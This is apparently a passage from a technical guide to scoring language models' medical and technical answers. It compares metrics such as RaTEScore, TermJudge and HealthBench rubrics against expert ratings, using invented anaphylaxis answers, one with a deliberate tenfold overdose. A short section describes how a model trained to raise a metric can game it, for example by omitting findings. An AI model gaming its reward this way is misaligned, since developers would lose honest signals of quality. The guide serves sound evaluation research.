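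Kim and colleagues had experts score 600 reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote from microscope images. HARE had a Pearson correlation of 0.61 with the expert scores, compared with 0.44 for the next-best metric and 0.05 for ROUGE-L. To balance the sample, Kim and colleagues excluded the 369 reports (61.5%) that the experts scored 0. The comparison therefore covers only reports that got something right, and HARE's ability to recognise worthless reports remains untested. HARE also doesn't handle negation or uncertainty, as the team acknowledges, so "no evidence of malignancy" could match "malignancy".

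### Averages and fitted weights

Once a builder has several scores, the easiest way to combine them is a plain average. Ahmed and colleagues use one for medical error correction. It combines only general metrics, so it isn't a hybrid metric, but it shows a common problem with averages. They cite the results of two systems from a 2024 competition:

| | PromptMind | HSE NLP |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.807 | 0.780 |
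| BLEURT | 0.747 | 0.756 |
| BERTScore (worked out from the average) | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| Average | 0.787 | 0.781 |

PromptMind is ahead on ROUGE-1, HSE NLP is ahead on BLEURT, and the two are level on BERTScore. PromptMind has the higher average because its lead on ROUGE-1 is about three times HSE NLP's lead on BLEURT. In a plain average, the score with the widest spread, here ROUGE-1, has the most influence, even if it is the least informative. Rescaling the scores to have the same spread before averaging prevents this.

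Another option is to fit the weights to data instead of choosing them by hand. RadCliQ, a metric for chest X-ray reports, combines BLEU, BERTScore, a similarity score from CheXbert and RadGraph F1, which compares the medical terms and relations in two reports. Its weights were fitted to radiologists' judgements. A fitted metric should agree better with experts on similar material, but Zhao and colleagues call the result less interpretable, and the weights may not suit a different kind of report. Two of RadCliQ's components are also narrow in scope, since CheXbert covers only 14 conditions and the original RadGraph was trained only on chest X-rays.

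Ladder-Score has fixed weights. It comes from Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *TCM-Ladder*, a benchmark of about 52,000 questions on traditional Chinese medicine that also includes images, audio and video. The formula is:

Ladder-Score = 0.4 × TermScore + 0.6 × SemanticScore

Ladder-Score combines TermScore, which measures whether the terminology is accurate and complete, with SemanticScore, which comes from a language model that grades several aspects of the answer. Because it relies partly on a model judge, Ladder-Score is more likely to detect a factual error than a metric built on embeddings.

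However, the weights limit how much the judge can lower an answer's total for an error. Suppose TermScore works like the plain term F1 above, so Answer B gets 1.0 and Answer A gets 0.67. If the judge gives Answer A full marks, its total is 0.87. Answer B, which contains the overdose, will rank above it unless the judge scores Answer B below 0.78. Even if the judge gives Answer B zero, its total is 0.4 because it uses the right words.

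### Judging the mismatches

All these metrics treat a term that differs from the expected one as a loss, whether or not it is a mistake. *TERMJUDGE* (2026) describes a metric for machine translation that counts the matches and has a language model judge the mismatches. It assesses how well a system translates technical terms throughout a document:

1. The program looks up the expected translation of each term in a glossary. If the glossary has none, it uses the translation that the system chose most often in the same document, after the judge has checked it.
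2. Wherever the translation matches the expected one, the program accepts it without consulting the judge. Terms that occur only once in the document go to the judge anyway.
3. For each mismatch, the judge decides whether the translation is an error and, if so, which of 13 kinds. The penalties run from 1 for a grammar mistake to 4 for a term left untranslated.
4. If it isn't an error, the judge decides whether the variation makes sense in the document, for example because the author is introducing an abbreviation.
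5. The document's score is the average penalty, so lower is better.

In one case, a system translated "treatment" into French as *traitement* throughout a document, while the glossary gave *thérapeutique*. Counting glossary terms would mark every occurrence as a failure, but the judge accepted them all. It did reject *incorporation de mots* as a translation of "word embedding", because French specialists don't use that phrase.

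On 3,373 terms that experts had labelled in geoscience articles, the judge found 61% of the errors, and 63% of the errors it reported were real. It accepted 40 of 65 invented literal translations, which are hard to recognise because they look like technical terms. Despite these errors, judging mismatches seems to work better than counting them. In a test with biomedical documents, the researchers measured how well each metric agreed with human ratings in separating pairs of translation systems. TermJudge scored 0.84, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for a simpler version that gave each mismatch a general quality score and 0.72 to 0.73 for glossary counting. When the researchers left out terms that occur only once in a document, the differences between metrics on this measure were no longer statistically significant.

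*TERMJUDGE* also shows how easily a term count can be inflated. Four language models translated two sets of documents, with and without the glossary's terms in their prompts. Glossary counting ranked every run with the terms above every run without them. The translations did improve, with the share of wrong terms falling from 18.6% to 9.3% on one set of documents, but glossary counting would have shown a gain even if they hadn't, because it counted the terms that the researchers had supplied. In the runs without the terms, glossary counting ranked the model Qwen first on that set, while TermJudge ranked it last.

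Answering a question differs from translating a text because a good answer can leave out a term that the reference contains. A benchmark builder could still borrow the method by matching terms automatically and sending those that don't match to a judge. But all the terms in Answer B match the reference, so the judge would never see the overdose. Numbers and conditions therefore need a separate check, even when the terms match.

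### Add, multiply, weight or gate

The metrics above combine their parts in different ways, and the choice of rule affects which answers score highest. The table applies four rules to the anaphylaxis answers, using the term F1 scores from the start of this section and two sets of invented learned similarity scores. In the first set, the trained model detects the errors in Answers B and C and gives them 0.20 each, with 0.90 for Answer A. In the second, it fails to detect the errors and gives 0.85 to Answer A, 0.95 to Answer B and 0.90 to Answer C.

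| Rule | A, errors noticed | B, errors noticed | C, errors noticed | A, errors missed | B, errors missed | C, errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add (average the two scores) | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Multiply | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Weight (as in TCMScore, without the length penalty) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Gate (zero if similarity is below 0.5, otherwise average) | 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

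Every rule ranks Answer A first when the trained model detects the errors, and the answer with the overdose first when it doesn't. Even when the model detects them, addition gives the answer with the overdose 0.60. Combining two scores can't add information that neither contains, so it makes sense to improve the scores themselves before adjusting the formula.

Adding the scores lets good terminology make up for a false statement. Multiplying them prevents that, but gives zero to a correct answer in plain language that contains none of the listed terms. Weighting has little effect on short answers, as TCMScore shows. A gate still seems the best choice where errors can injure someone, but the builder should test it on correct answers too, because an unreliable entailment model will push some of them below the threshold.

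Evaluators can also report the scores separately. *DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 18 language models explain a patient's condition and care at the end of a hospital stay. For the written summaries, it reports an F1 for UMLS concepts alongside ROUGE and BLEURT, with no combined score. Readers have more scores to interpret, but evaluators don't have to justify a weight of 0.4 or 0.6.

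### Negation, numbers and units

The comparison needs to account for negation. RaTEScore does this by giving "pleural effusion" a different type when the report rules it out. The same method could use separate labels for findings that are present, absent, uncertain or conditional. Answer C would need the conditional label because it recommends adrenaline only if antihistamines fail. With its five types, RaTEScore would probably treat "adrenaline" in Answer C the same as in the reference answer.

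None of the metrics in this section has a documented step for converting units. PsychBench tests models on doses and laboratory values in a separate set of multiple-choice questions about the patient's records, which can be scored exactly against an answer key. These questions test whether a model can find a number in a text, but they can't check the doses in a free-text recommendation.

For free text, a builder could add a program that checks numbers. It finds each number along with its unit and what it measures, converts the numbers to a common unit, and compares them with the values that experts have approved.

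| | Dose | Time until the second dose |
|---|---|---|
| Approved values | 0.3 to 0.5 mg | 5 minutes |
| Answer A | 500 micrograms = 0.5 mg: pass | "five minutes": pass |
| Answer B | 5 mg: **fail** | 5 minutes: pass |
| Answer C | 0.5 mg: pass | Missing |

The matching step has to record what each number measures, because otherwise the 5 in Answer B's "5 mg" could match the 5 in the reference answer's "5 minutes". Converting between units can also require professional knowledge. An answer of "0.5 ml of 1 in 1,000 adrenaline" gives the right dose without mentioning milligrams, because that solution contains 1 mg per millilitre. A dose per kilogram can be converted to a total dose only if the patient's weight is known. Similar mistakes are possible in finance and law, such as confusing a rise of 2% with a rise of 2 percentage points, or 30 days with one month.

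The result works best as a gate, since one wrong dose would hardly change an average.

The number check misses the error in Answer C, which gives the right dose in the wrong circumstances. Catching that error takes a judge, a list of required facts or a better entailment model. To train such a model, a builder could take correct explanations, change one thing at a time, such as multiplying a dose by ten, removing a "not" or adding a condition, and label each altered copy as a contradiction. These examples would be much closer to real mistakes than the explanations of unrelated questions that Yue and colleagues used. The training set should include every kind of error that matters, since training NegBLEURT on negated sentences did little to improve how it handles numbers.

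## Testing a metric against expert judgement

A metric can follow from a sensible idea and still give scores that experts would reject. Metric validation is how a builder finds out. A full validation has seven steps:

1. Collect answers of varied quality from several systems, and preferably from people too.
2. Have several experts rate each answer without knowing who or what wrote it.
3. Measure how well the experts agree with each other.
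4. Correlate the metric's scores with the experts' ratings.
5. Calculate an interval for the correlation, and for the metric's lead over simpler metrics.
6. Repeat the test on systems and subjects that played no part in the metric's design.
7. Insert known errors into good answers and check that the score falls.

Papers that introduce a metric usually report the correlation from the fourth step, and the other steps show how far to trust it. RaTEScore, the radiology metric that compares medical terms by meaning and type, is the main example here because its developers and several later teams have tested it in different ways.

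### Choosing the answers to rate

RaTEScore's first test used ReXVal, a set of rated chest X-ray reports. Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) describe the set in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*. They drew 50 X-ray studies at random and paired each radiologist's report with four other reports, making 200 pairs. Six radiologists, who didn't know where the reports came from, counted errors of six kinds, such as false findings, missed findings and wrong locations. They also marked each error as clinically significant or not.

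The four other reports are real reports on other patients, not model outputs. Each was the closest match to the original according to one of four metrics: BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity or RadGraph F1. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the set therefore contains mostly good reports and may not represent those that differ greatly from the original.

Zhao and colleagues built a second set, RaTE-Eval, to go beyond chest X-rays. It has 2,215 pairs of sentences and 1,856 pairs of longer texts, covering nine types of imaging and 22 parts of the body. They chose the pairs in a similar way, using BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore, CIDEr (a metric for image captions) and RaTEScore itself to find the closest match to each reference.

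In both sets, some of the metrics under test helped to choose the test material, which can bias the result in either direction. If all the pairs are near the top of a metric's range, its scores vary little, which lowers its correlation. If a metric picks bad matches, they count against it but not against the other metrics.

Collecting outputs from real systems is safer. *Beyond Text Matching* (Shang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of tools that explain compiled computer programs, used outputs from eight models for each task, ranging from small specialised models to large general ones. Three experts annotated 1,233 samples without knowing which model had produced them. Another option is to mix sources deliberately, as *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) did for its RadPref set, which combined reports written by a model, reports picked at random, close matches, and reports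 that a language model had altered.

### The limit set by the experts

A metric can't agree perfectly with experts who disagree with each other. The size of this limit depends on how many experts rate each answer, because averaging cancels part of their individual errors. If *ρ* is the reliability of one expert's ratings and *k* is the number of experts, the highest Pearson correlation that a perfect metric can expect with their average is:

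highest correlation = √( *kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) )

The formula assumes that the experts make independent errors. For *RadRef*, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists mark false and missed findings in 200 chest X-ray reports, and the reliability of one reader's error count was only 0.21. With readers like these, the limits would be:

| Readers per report | Highest expected correlation |
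|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.90 |

A correlation of 0.55 would be close to perfect against two such readers but mediocre against sixteen. A published correlation is hard to judge without knowing how well the experts agreed with each other, and the main text of the RaTEScore paper doesn't report this for its radiologists.

Schwartz and colleagues report that when the two readers ranked reports on the same X-ray by missed findings, the Kendall correlation between their rankings was 0.39. The RadRef metric, which checks a report against the X-ray without needing a reference, had a correlation of 0.30 with the readers' average. The intervals are wide (0.20 to 0.55 for the readers and 0.10 to 0.47 for the metric), but the metric may agree with the readers nearly as well as they agree with each other.

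A metric can agree with one expert more often than a second expert does. When ranking pairs of model-written reports by false findings, the CRIMSON metric agreed with the second reader 76% of the time, while the first reader's counts agreed only 57.5% of the time. This doesn't make the metric better than a radiologist, because the first reader's own inconsistencies also lower the agreement between the two readers. If agreement is this poor, the builder should first check whether the rating instructions are clear, since adding raters won't make a vague question clearer.

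### How many answers are enough

Small samples give very uncertain correlations. The usual 95% interval for a Pearson correlation *r* from *n* independent answers comes from converting *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)) (Fisher's transformation), adding and subtracting 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and converting both results back to correlations. With 18 answers and a correlation of 0.5, *z* is 0.549 and the margin is 1.96/√15 = 0.506. The interval for *z* is 0.043 to 1.055, which corresponds to correlations of 0.04 to 0.78.

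| Independent answers | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 18 | 0.04 to 0.78 |
| 39 | 0.22 to 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

The human evaluation of TCMBench used 18 questions. With so few, a correlation of 0.5 between TCMScore and expert judgement would have left open whether the metric was almost useless or very good.

Small studies are common in other fields too. Seibert (2026), in *Comparing Domain-Model Similarity Metrics Against Human Expert Ratings*, tested five metrics for software design diagrams on 39 comparisons and found that none was best overall. Some came closest to the expert ratings on average, while others were better at matching the order in which experts ranked the comparisons. A metric that always scores 0.2 too low still gets the order right, so it is good enough for ranking answers but not for deciding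 whether an answer passes a fixed mark.

The number of independent answers can also be smaller than it looks. ReXVal has 200 pairs, but each group of four shares an X-ray and a reference, so the real uncertainty is probably between the values in the rows for 50 and 200. A bootstrap can account for this grouping. The program draws 50 studies at random with replacement, keeps all four pairs from each study it draws, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting correlations form the interval.

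### A small lead on ReXVal

Zhao and colleagues correlated each metric with the average number of errors that the six radiologists counted:

| Metric | Kendall correlation on ReXVal |
|---|---|
| RaTEScore | 0.527 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.515 |
| BERTScore | 0.511 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.499 |
| BLEU | 0.462 |

If we ignore ties, a metric with a Kendall correlation of *τ* ranks a fraction (1 + *τ*)/2 of all pairs in the same order as the experts. That fraction is 76.4% for RaTEScore and 75.6% for BERTScore, a difference of only 0.8 percentage points.

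The table has no intervals, but Baharoon and colleagues later calculated some. They counted only clinically significant errors and analysed the reports separately according to which metric had selected them, with 50 pairs in each group:

| | Selected by CheXbert | Selected by BERTScore | Selected by RadGraph | Selected by BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaTEScore | 0.39 (0.17 to 0.57) | 0.49 (0.32 to 0.65) | 0.57 (0.42 to 0.70) | 0.54 (0.39 to 0.68) |
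| BERTScore | 0.52 (0.35 to 0.67) | 0.49 (0.30 to 0.66) | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.61) | 0.58 (0.41 to 0.72) |
| RadGraph | 0.41 (0.19 to 0.61) | 0.54 (0.36 to 0.68) | 0.59 (0.46 to 0.71) | 0.64 (0.50 to 0.75) |

The average across the four groups is 0.50 for RaTEScore, 0.51 for BERTScore and 0.55 for RadGraph, so RaTEScore drops from first to last of the three. The choice of errors and the software differ from the first study, and RaTEScore's lead was not robust to these changes. For some metrics, the correlation also depends heavily on how the reports were selected. BLEU's correlation was 0.52 on reports selected using BLEU and 0.13 on those selected using RadGraph.

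When two metrics have scored the same reports, calculating the difference between them in every bootstrap sample is a better test than checking whether their intervals overlap. Their errors are partly correlated, so the intervals can overlap even when one metric is better. When Schwartz and colleagues ran this test on ReXVal, the share of comparisons on which CRIMSON agreed with the radiologists was 8.3 percentage points higher than RadRef's, but the interval for that difference ran from −1.4 to 17.3.

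They also found a more basic problem with ReXVal. Report length alone had a Kendall correlation of 0.546 with the number of false and missed findings, presumably because a longer report has more statements that can be wrong. A "metric" that simply preferred short reports would therefore do about as well as anything in the first table. (The comparison isn't exact, since Schwartz and colleagues used only two of the six kinds of error.)

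When the comparison was limited to reports on the same X-ray, the correlations fell sharply, to 0.28 for RadGraph F1, 0.13 for BERTScore and 0.00 for ROUGE-L. GREEN, a metric that uses a language model to find and count errors, reached 0.40. Some of the fall may be because the four reports on one X-ray are often similar in quality. But much of the metrics' apparent success on the full set probably came from distinguishing short, simple cases from long, complicated ones. The study didn't include RaTEScore, so it is unclear how much its correlation of 0.527 would fall in the same comparison.

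Zhao and colleagues had noticed part of this problem. ReXVal counts one error in a single sentence the same as one error in twenty sentences, so they divided the number of errors by the number of possible errors for the sentence pairs in RaTE-Eval.

### Fitted weights and new reports

RaTEScore again had the highest correlations on RaTE-Eval, but it had an advantage because Zhao and colleagues had fitted its weights and mismatch penalty to 80% of the radiologists' ratings in this set. They reserved the other 20% for testing, which avoids testing the metric on the same ratings used to fit it. Still, the reserved ratings come from the same project, with the same rating rules and the same way of choosing pairs, and nobody tuned the rival metrics to ratings from this set.

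The team also chose the embedding model that did best on the sentence ratings, so the main reported correlation for sentences, 0.54, is probably a little high. Even with these advantages, the metric had only a small lead on the longer texts. Its Kendall correlation was 0.462, against 0.453 for SPICE, a metric designed for image captions.

ReXVal is a fairer test of the weights because other radiologists rated it. A test on reports from systems that didn't exist when the metric was designed is fairer still. Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, ran one. A model wrote ten reports for each of 97 X-ray studies, and radiologists compared all 970 with the images. A report was acceptable if everything clinically relevant in it was correct, and 39.4% of the reports passed. The team then averaged each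 metric's scores and the verdicts for each study:

| Metric | Spearman correlation with acceptability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.70 | 0.56 to 0.80 |
| BERTScore | 0.47 | 0.28 to 0.62 |
| RaTEScore | 0.40 | 0.21 to 0.57 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.37 | 0.18 to 0.54 |
| BLEU | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.46 |
| CheXbert F1 | −0.13 | −0.34 to 0.09 |

RaTEScore is informative about new reports, but it no longer outperforms BERTScore. The averages reflect both the quality of the reports and the difficulty of the cases, and all the generated reports came from one model. The radiologists also judged 30 of the 97 original reports, which served as references, unacceptable, so a metric that compares a model's report with the reference would sometimes penalise the model for being right.

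*RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found even weaker results with three report-writing models and 208 studies. Across all 624 reports, the Kendall correlation with the number of significant errors (with the sign reversed, so higher is better) was 0.18 for GREEN, 0.03 for BERTScore and 0.01 for RadGraph. The last two are indistinguishable from zero, although both metrics score above 0.5 on ReXVal. The correlation for CheXbert was −0.07, so it tended to give higher scores to reports with more errors.

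A breakdown by type of error is more informative. Within each study, CheXbert's correlation with the number of missed findings was 0.50, but no metric reliably tracked false findings, wrong locations or wrong severity. A team concerned mainly about false findings would therefore learn little from CheXbert.

It also matters who runs the test. RaTEScore and CRIMSON each came first in the paper that introduced them. In *ReportQA* (2026), a third metric, QAScore, beats RaTEScore and GREEN on 100 report pairs, with a Kendall correlation of 0.39. Baharoon and colleagues also report that CRIMSON passed all 30 cases in RadJudge, a set of difficult comparisons, while GREEN passed ten, RaTEScore eight and BERTScore six, but they wrote those cases themselves, partly to illustrate the principles behind CRIMSON. Developers naturally test for the faults they set out to fix, so none of this is improper,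 but results from teams with no metric of their own in the comparison, like the one from Kontogeorgis and colleagues, deserve more weight.

### Ranking systems and grading answers

Many users only want to know which of several systems is better, and a metric can be good enough for that even if it grades individual answers poorly.

In *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) tested this with patients' questions about a hospital stay. For each of 100 cases, 28 systems received a question and an extract from clinical notes, and each wrote an answer of up to 75 words. Three medical students, from a pool of 26, rated each of the 2,800 answers on whether it answered the question, used the evidence in the notes, and used general medical knowledge. Soni and Demner-Fushman then ranked the systems by these ratings and by each automatic metric.

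For answering the question, BERTScore with a clinician's answer as the reference came closest to the students' ranking, with a Kendall correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.44 for ROUGE-1. The correlations in MORQA were mostly much weaker. This may be because they were with expert ratings of individual answers, and averaging scores over many answers can make a weak correlation much stronger.

Suppose each answer's rating and metric score both equal the system's true quality plus independent noise, and the noise has nine times the variance of the quality. The correlation between ratings and metric scores for single answers is then 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. Averaging over 100 answers per system divides the noise variance by 100, so the correlation between the systems' average ratings and average metric scores is 1/(1 + 0.09) = 0.92.

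The students' ratings show the same pattern. The students often disagreed about individual answers, with a kappa of 0.35 for whether the answer addressed the question and 0.16 for the use of medical knowledge. But ranking by one rating per answer gave almost the same order as ranking by all three (Kendall correlation 0.96 for addressing the question). This correlation is slightly inflated because the single ratings are part of the full set.

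Averaging removes only random noise. If a metric favours long answers and one system always writes them, the bias remains in the average, however many questions there are. This is probably why some averages across models were misleading in the astronomy study, where BLEU's correlation was −0.60.

The choice of reference can create such a bias. Soni and Demner-Fushman also scored the answers against a text made of the patient's question and the relevant sentences from the notes. With this reference, BERTScore correlated negatively with the ratings of how well the answers addressed the question, and BLEU's correlation was −0.39. Systems that merely repeated the notes would have scored well, but the students marked down answers that rephrased the evidence without addressing the question. The same kind of reference worked well for assessing how the answers used the evidence. SARI, a word-overlap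 metric for rewritten text, reached correlations of 0.55 to 0.66 with those ratings, depending on how the researchers combined them. A metric is therefore valid only for a particular quality and kind of reference.

The study's evidence is about systems, although its title refers to good and bad responses. A Kendall correlation of 0.56 among 28 systems means about 83 of the 378 possible pairs are in the wrong order. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.72, and 0.56 is the best of many results. BERTScore could probably separate a strong system from a weak one here, but it would be a poor way to choose between two systems with similar scores. The study also doesn't support using it to decide whether a patient should see a particular answer.

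### What a difference in averages proves

Some papers validate a metric by showing that correct answers score higher on average than wrong ones. Wang and colleagues did this for the entity scores in PsychBench. A significant difference shows that the metric contains some information about correctness, but possibly very little.

Suppose correct answers average 0.60 on a metric and wrong answers 0.56, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 500 answers of each kind, the standard error of the difference is 0.10 × √(2/500) = 0.0063. The difference is more than six standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But if the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one only 61% of the time. A pass mark halfway between the averages would classify 58% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for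 a coin toss.

Testing more answers makes the difference more statistically significant, but it doesn't make the metric better at sorting them. For example, across the 970 reports in Kontogeorgis and colleagues' study, the correlation between CheXbert scores and acceptability was −0.07, with a P value of 0.03. That correlation is significant by the usual standard, but it is tiny and in the wrong direction.

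The 61% in the example is a more useful figure to publish than the P value. It is easy to calculate from real scores by comparing every correct answer with every wrong one. A plot of the two distributions is even better, because it shows how many wrong answers would pass at any pass mark.

### Synonyms, opposites and inserted errors

A metric's correlation with expert judgement depends on which errors occur in the sample. If few answers contain a negated finding or a wrong dose, ignoring such errors barely lowers the metric's correlation. The last step of validation is therefore to introduce these errors into answers deliberately.

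Zhao and colleagues tested how metrics handle negation by comparing their scores for synonymous and opposite rewrites. RaTEScore and CheXbert each scored the synonymous version higher in about 67% of cases, while BERTScore did so in only 14%. On ReXVal, RaTEScore and BERTScore differ by only 0.016.

The two tests differ so much because shared wording and shared meaning usually go together in ordinary reports but not in the rewrites. An ordinary report that shares more words with the reference tends to share more findings too, so a metric can measure either one and get a similar correlation. In the rewrites, the synonymous version changes many words but keeps the meaning, while the opposite version may change little more than the word "no". A metric that measures wording therefore gets the rewrites systematically wrong.

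That is why BERTScore is far below the 50% expected from guessing. Ignoring ties, reversing its scores would give 86%, well above RaTEScore, but a reversed BERTScore would be absurd as a metric for real reports. The test shows what a metric responds to, but a good result isn't enough to show that the metric grades well, so a builder also needs to compare its scores with expert ratings. CheXbert nearly matched RaTEScore here (the gap is three or four reports), but its Kendall correlation with the radiologists' ratings of longer texts was only 0.29, against 0.46 for RaTEScore.

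Other errors need their own tests, and the procedure is simple. Take answers that experts have approved, make one harmful change in each, and record how often the score falls. Then make harmless changes to the same answers and check that the score falls less. Answer A from the anaphylaxis question shows why both are necessary:

| Version of Answer A | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| Original (500 micrograms, "five minutes") | 0.43 |
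| Harmful change: 5,000 micrograms | 0.43 |
| Harmless change: "five min" | 0.38 |

The tenfold overdose doesn't change the score because "500" wasn't in the reference. The abbreviation lowers the score because it removes a word that the answer shared with the reference.

Builders in radiology can start from *ReXErr-v1*, which contains altered versions of most of the reports in MIMIC-CXR, the large public collection that ReXVal also draws on. A language model inserted three errors into each report from a list of common human and AI mistakes, and radiologists advised on the design. The versions with errors in single sentences are probably more useful for testing a metric, because it is hard to tell which of three errors in a report changed the score. Results should be separate for each type of error, since an average could hide a complete failure on doses.

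Another easy check is to shuffle the reports. Schwartz and colleagues randomly reassigned the ReXVal reports 20 times and recalculated how well each metric agreed with the radiologists. GREEN's real agreement was 4.8 standard deviations above its shuffled average, BERTScore's was 1.9 above, and BLEU's was 0.1 below. BLEU's scores therefore held no detectable information about the quality of individual reports.

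### Training a model on the metric

Validation of a metric applies only to the kind of answers that the experts rated. If developers then train a model to score higher on the metric, the model's answers change, and the metric may no longer correlate with expert ratings.

Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's real quality and some irrelevant feature, such as how closely its phrasing follows the usual style. If the two vary independently and by the same amount, the score has a correlation of 0.71 with quality, which would be an excellent result for a metric. Training rewards any change that raises the score. If phrasing is easier to change than quality, most of the gain will come from phrasing, and the answers will hardly improve. The correlation measured before training does not show whether this will happen.

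Schwartz and colleagues compared an empty report, containing no findings, with reports by the model MAIRA-2 on 150 X-ray studies. BERTScore rated the empty report higher in 90.7% of cases, counting ties as half, while GREEN did so in 10.7%. A developer who trained a model only to raise its BERTScore might therefore end up with one that leaves out most of the findings. This comparison takes very little time and is worth running before using a metric as a training target.

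Developers use these metrics in training. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Quality and Diversity through Reinforcement Learning* describes earlier report-writing models trained with rewards from RadGraph and BERTScore, and notes that their reports were still repetitive and lacked diversity. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) uses the average of three RadGraph scores as its training reward and includes RadGraph F1 in its final evaluation. The reward and RadGraph F1 have different formulas but extract terms and relations in the same way. A gain in RadGraph F1 is therefore weak evidence of better reports, because the model was trained to raise a very similar score. The evaluation also includes GREEN, which is more informative because it wasn't part of the reward.

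That example doesn't show that the reports got worse. A metric can remain useful after moderate training, but its scores alone don't show whether it has. The builder should keep at least one good metric out of training altogether and have experts rate a fresh sample of the trained model's answers. If the metric's scores have risen and the experts' ratings haven't, the metric should be validated again before anyone uses it to compare that model with others.

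## Grading with expert rubrics and model judges

Comparison with a single reference text needs many repairs before it can cope with synonyms, units and conditions. A rubric avoids the comparison. For each question, experts write a list of criteria and give each one points, with negative points for things that a good answer must not do. A model judge then reads the answer and decides, one criterion at a time, whether the answer meets it:

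score = points for all criteria met, including negative ones / total positive points available

### A rubric for the anaphylaxis question

Here is a five-criterion rubric of the kind an expert might write at a first attempt:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives adrenaline first, without waiting for another drug | +4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Injects it into the thigh muscle | +3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
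| Gives a dose of 0.3 to 0.5 mg | +2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Repeats the dose after 5 minutes if there is no improvement | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives a single dose above 1 mg | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Score | | 10/10 = 1.0 | 6/10 = 0.6 | 5/10 = 0.5 |

Answer A gets full marks despite its different wording, provided the judge treats 500 micrograms as equal to 0.5 mg. But Answer B still scores 0.6 despite its tenfold overdose, more than Answer C. If the penalty for an overdose is *p* points, Answer B scores (8 − *p*)/10. It falls below Answer C once *p* is more than 3 and below zero once *p* is more than 8, so a penalty of 10 gives it −0.2. The judge's verdicts don't change, so only the weight on the dose determines whether Answer B ranks second or last. Experts should therefore agree on the weights as well as the criteria before anyone tests a model.

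A criterion worded as "Gives a dose of 0.3 to 0.5 mg" is also better than "Gives the correct dose", because the judge doesn't have to supply the correct range itself.

### HealthBench

The best-known medical benchmark of this kind is OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025. OpenAI developed its 5,000 conversations and their criteria with 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. The conversations are simulated, some by models and some by people looking for weaknesses, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty. Selecting for difficulty may also have concentrated faulty criteria in the set, much as it concentrates wrong answer keys.

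The model under test replies to the user's last message. GPT-4.1 then judges the reply, as HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes. In an example from Inspect Evals, a woman with type 2 diabetes who is afraid of needles asks about starting insulin. The rubric gives 7 points for instructions on safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear, 5 for explaining why she needs insulin and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It deducts 8 points for invented clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation. A reply that meets all four positive criteria scores 22/22. If it also invents a clinical fact, it scores 14/22, or 0.64.

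Across the benchmark, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, so a reply can gain a lot by mentioning more things. Another 33% concern accuracy, and the rest cover awareness of context, communication and following instructions.

### How often the judge agrees with physicians

OpenAI checked the judge against physicians' verdicts on the same replies and criteria. The test set has more than 60,000 examples, each with a majority verdict of "met" or "not met". The measure is **macro F1**, the average of two F1 scores, one for finding the criteria that physicians marked "met" and one for finding those they marked "not met".

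Like kappa, macro F1 exposes a judge that always gives the commoner verdict. Suppose physicians mark 80 of 100 criteria "met" and 20 "not met":

| | Judge that always says "met" | More careful judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "met" verdicts | 80 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Correct "not met" verdicts | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Plain agreement | 80% | 86% |
| F1 for "met" | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| F1 for "not met" | 0 | 0.67 |
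| Macro F1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Macro F1, however, does not account for how many points each criterion is worth. In the anaphylaxis rubric with the heavier penalty, a wrong verdict on the overdose changes the score by 1.0 and a wrong verdict on the repeat dose changes it by 0.1, but each counts as one error. A builder should also report how often the judge misses the most heavily weighted criteria.

How closely a model judge agrees with experts depends on the judge's task. Judges that matched short answers with a key (Nananukul and Kejriwal) or checked single statements (K-QA) usually reached the experts' verdict, while MORQA's judges, which rated whole answers, correlated only modestly with the experts. The studies used different scales, but their results fit the idea behind rubrics, which is to break a vague judgement into narrow ones.

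Even with a fixed rubric, the score depends on the judge. Inspect Evals reran HealthBench with GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older model than GPT-4.1:

| Model | Test | Published score | Rerun with GPT-4o mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | All 5,000 conversations | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | All 5,000 conversations | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| o3 | 250 conversations | 0.60 | 0.51 |
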